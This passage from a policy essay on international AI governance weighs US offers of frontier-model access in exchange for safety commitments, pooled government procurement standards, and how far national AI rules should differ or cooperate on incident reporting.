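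The United States could also offer other countries assured access to its best models if they made safety and security commitments. A country might promise that its hosts would keep logs, report serious incidents and protect weights from theft. In return it would get some protection against a shutdown like the one in June 2026. Stanford FSI thinks countries may want such access for a few special purposes even if cheaper open-weight models are good enough for most work.

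A country's decision could be put very simply. Let V be the extra value of frontier access over the best alternative, C the cost of the safety commitments, and p the chance that the United States keeps its promise. If the country has to pay C either way, the deal is worth accepting when

p × V > C

If V is $100 million a year and C is $40 million, the country should accept only if it thinks the promise has more than a 40 percent chance of holding. If open-weight models improve and V falls to $50 million, the country would need to think that chance is above 80 percent.

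Participants in the Stanford and Carnegie workshop doubted each part of this calculation. Many countries don't currently see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, which lowers p. Catastrophic risks seem remote to governments that are more worried about jobs and development, so they may see C as a cost with no benefit. The United States may also bargain seriously only with countries that have something it wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it isn't clear what other countries could offer. Even those assets may lose their bargaining value once a country threatens to withhold them, because American companies would look for other suppliers.

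The deal is also awkward to enforce, because the obvious response to a country that breaks its promises is to cut off its access, which is what sovereign AI is supposed to protect it from. A published agreement with warnings, a right to reply and a gradual withdrawal of access would be more reassuring than another private letter. Some philanthropic organisations are already brokering agreements between American developers and poorer countries for particular uses, but Stanford FSI doubts that these ad hoc deals will necessarily grow into a system.

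Countries that stay out of the deal can use open-weight models, many of them Chinese, without making promises to Washington. The deal would therefore have the weakest coverage in countries that trust the United States least. If American developers pulled far ahead, the offer would become more attractive, but losing access would also do more harm.

### Buying to a common standard

Governments outside the United States and China could instead agree on common contract terms for the AI services they buy. These might require every AI provider to name its base model, keep logs, admit inspectors, report incidents and have a tested way to shut the service down. Because the customer would set these terms, they could bind small hosts that fall below the thresholds in safety laws.

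Pooling purchases gives each government more bargaining power. If ten governments each spend $50 million a year on AI services, a provider that refuses their shared terms loses a $500 million market instead of a $50 million one. A small provider also benefits because it can prepare one set of documents and sell to all ten. Tanner and colleagues recommend using procurement and technical standards to make systems compatible and easier to replace, as part of what they call "managed interdependence".

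The Stanford memo discusses a more ambitious version, a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware independent of both the United States and China. It would work only if a coalition of middle powers agreed on standards for buying and using AI. The memo predicts serious collective action problems. Each government would like to buy a cheap but poorly documented service while the others refuse it, and each may want the standards to suit its own national company. Tanner and colleagues similarly warn that sovereign AI can become a cover for protectionism.

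The US government might also see the third stack as a threat and offer individual countries better deals to break up the coalition. If four of the ten governments accepted, the remaining six would have a $300 million market. That might still influence a provider with $50 million in revenue, but it would matter much less to Microsoft. A provider could also sell a well-monitored service to the six and a cheaper, unmonitored one to other customers.

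Common contracts would keep some of their value even with few members. A hospital that insists on logs gets them even if other hospitals don't ask for them. But procurement terms can't constrain a company that sells hacking tools to criminals, or a person running a model at home.

### How much should the rules differ?

Bryson thinks countries should keep their own rules but cooperate on enforcement. Regions could also bargain collectively, as the EU does. Bryson thinks the United Nations should spread good practice but not become a central enforcer, because governments could turn a central enforcer into a weapon.

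Different rules can also work as experiments. South Korea requires safety incidents to be reported within 24 hours, while California allows 15 days. After a few years, supervisors might learn whether the shorter deadline brings useful early warnings or too many hasty reports. To do so, they would need both places to record incidents in a similar way, and they would have to allow for differences in the laws and the companies. An experiment with dangerous models may also harm people in countries that never agreed to it.

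The law professor Kettemann (2026) argues in *Global AI governance essential in a divided world* that splitting the world into rival blocs would reduce transparency and shared oversight, making cross-border harms harder to manage. He gives no measurements, but the BCCI case illustrates the problem, since each supervisor knew only part of the truth. Kettemann accepts that countries may want to control critical infrastructure and sensitive data, but he wants them to cooperate on safety research, technical standards and the governance of frontier models.

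These positions are fairly compatible. France and Kenya could set different penalties and privacy rules but still use the same incident report form, emergency contact list and labels for each version of a base model. If a hospital in Nairobi found that a model was giving dangerous advice, a French supervisor could then quickly tell which French hosts were running it. Neither government would have to give up any power over its own companies, but each would have to know who its hosts were and make them report.
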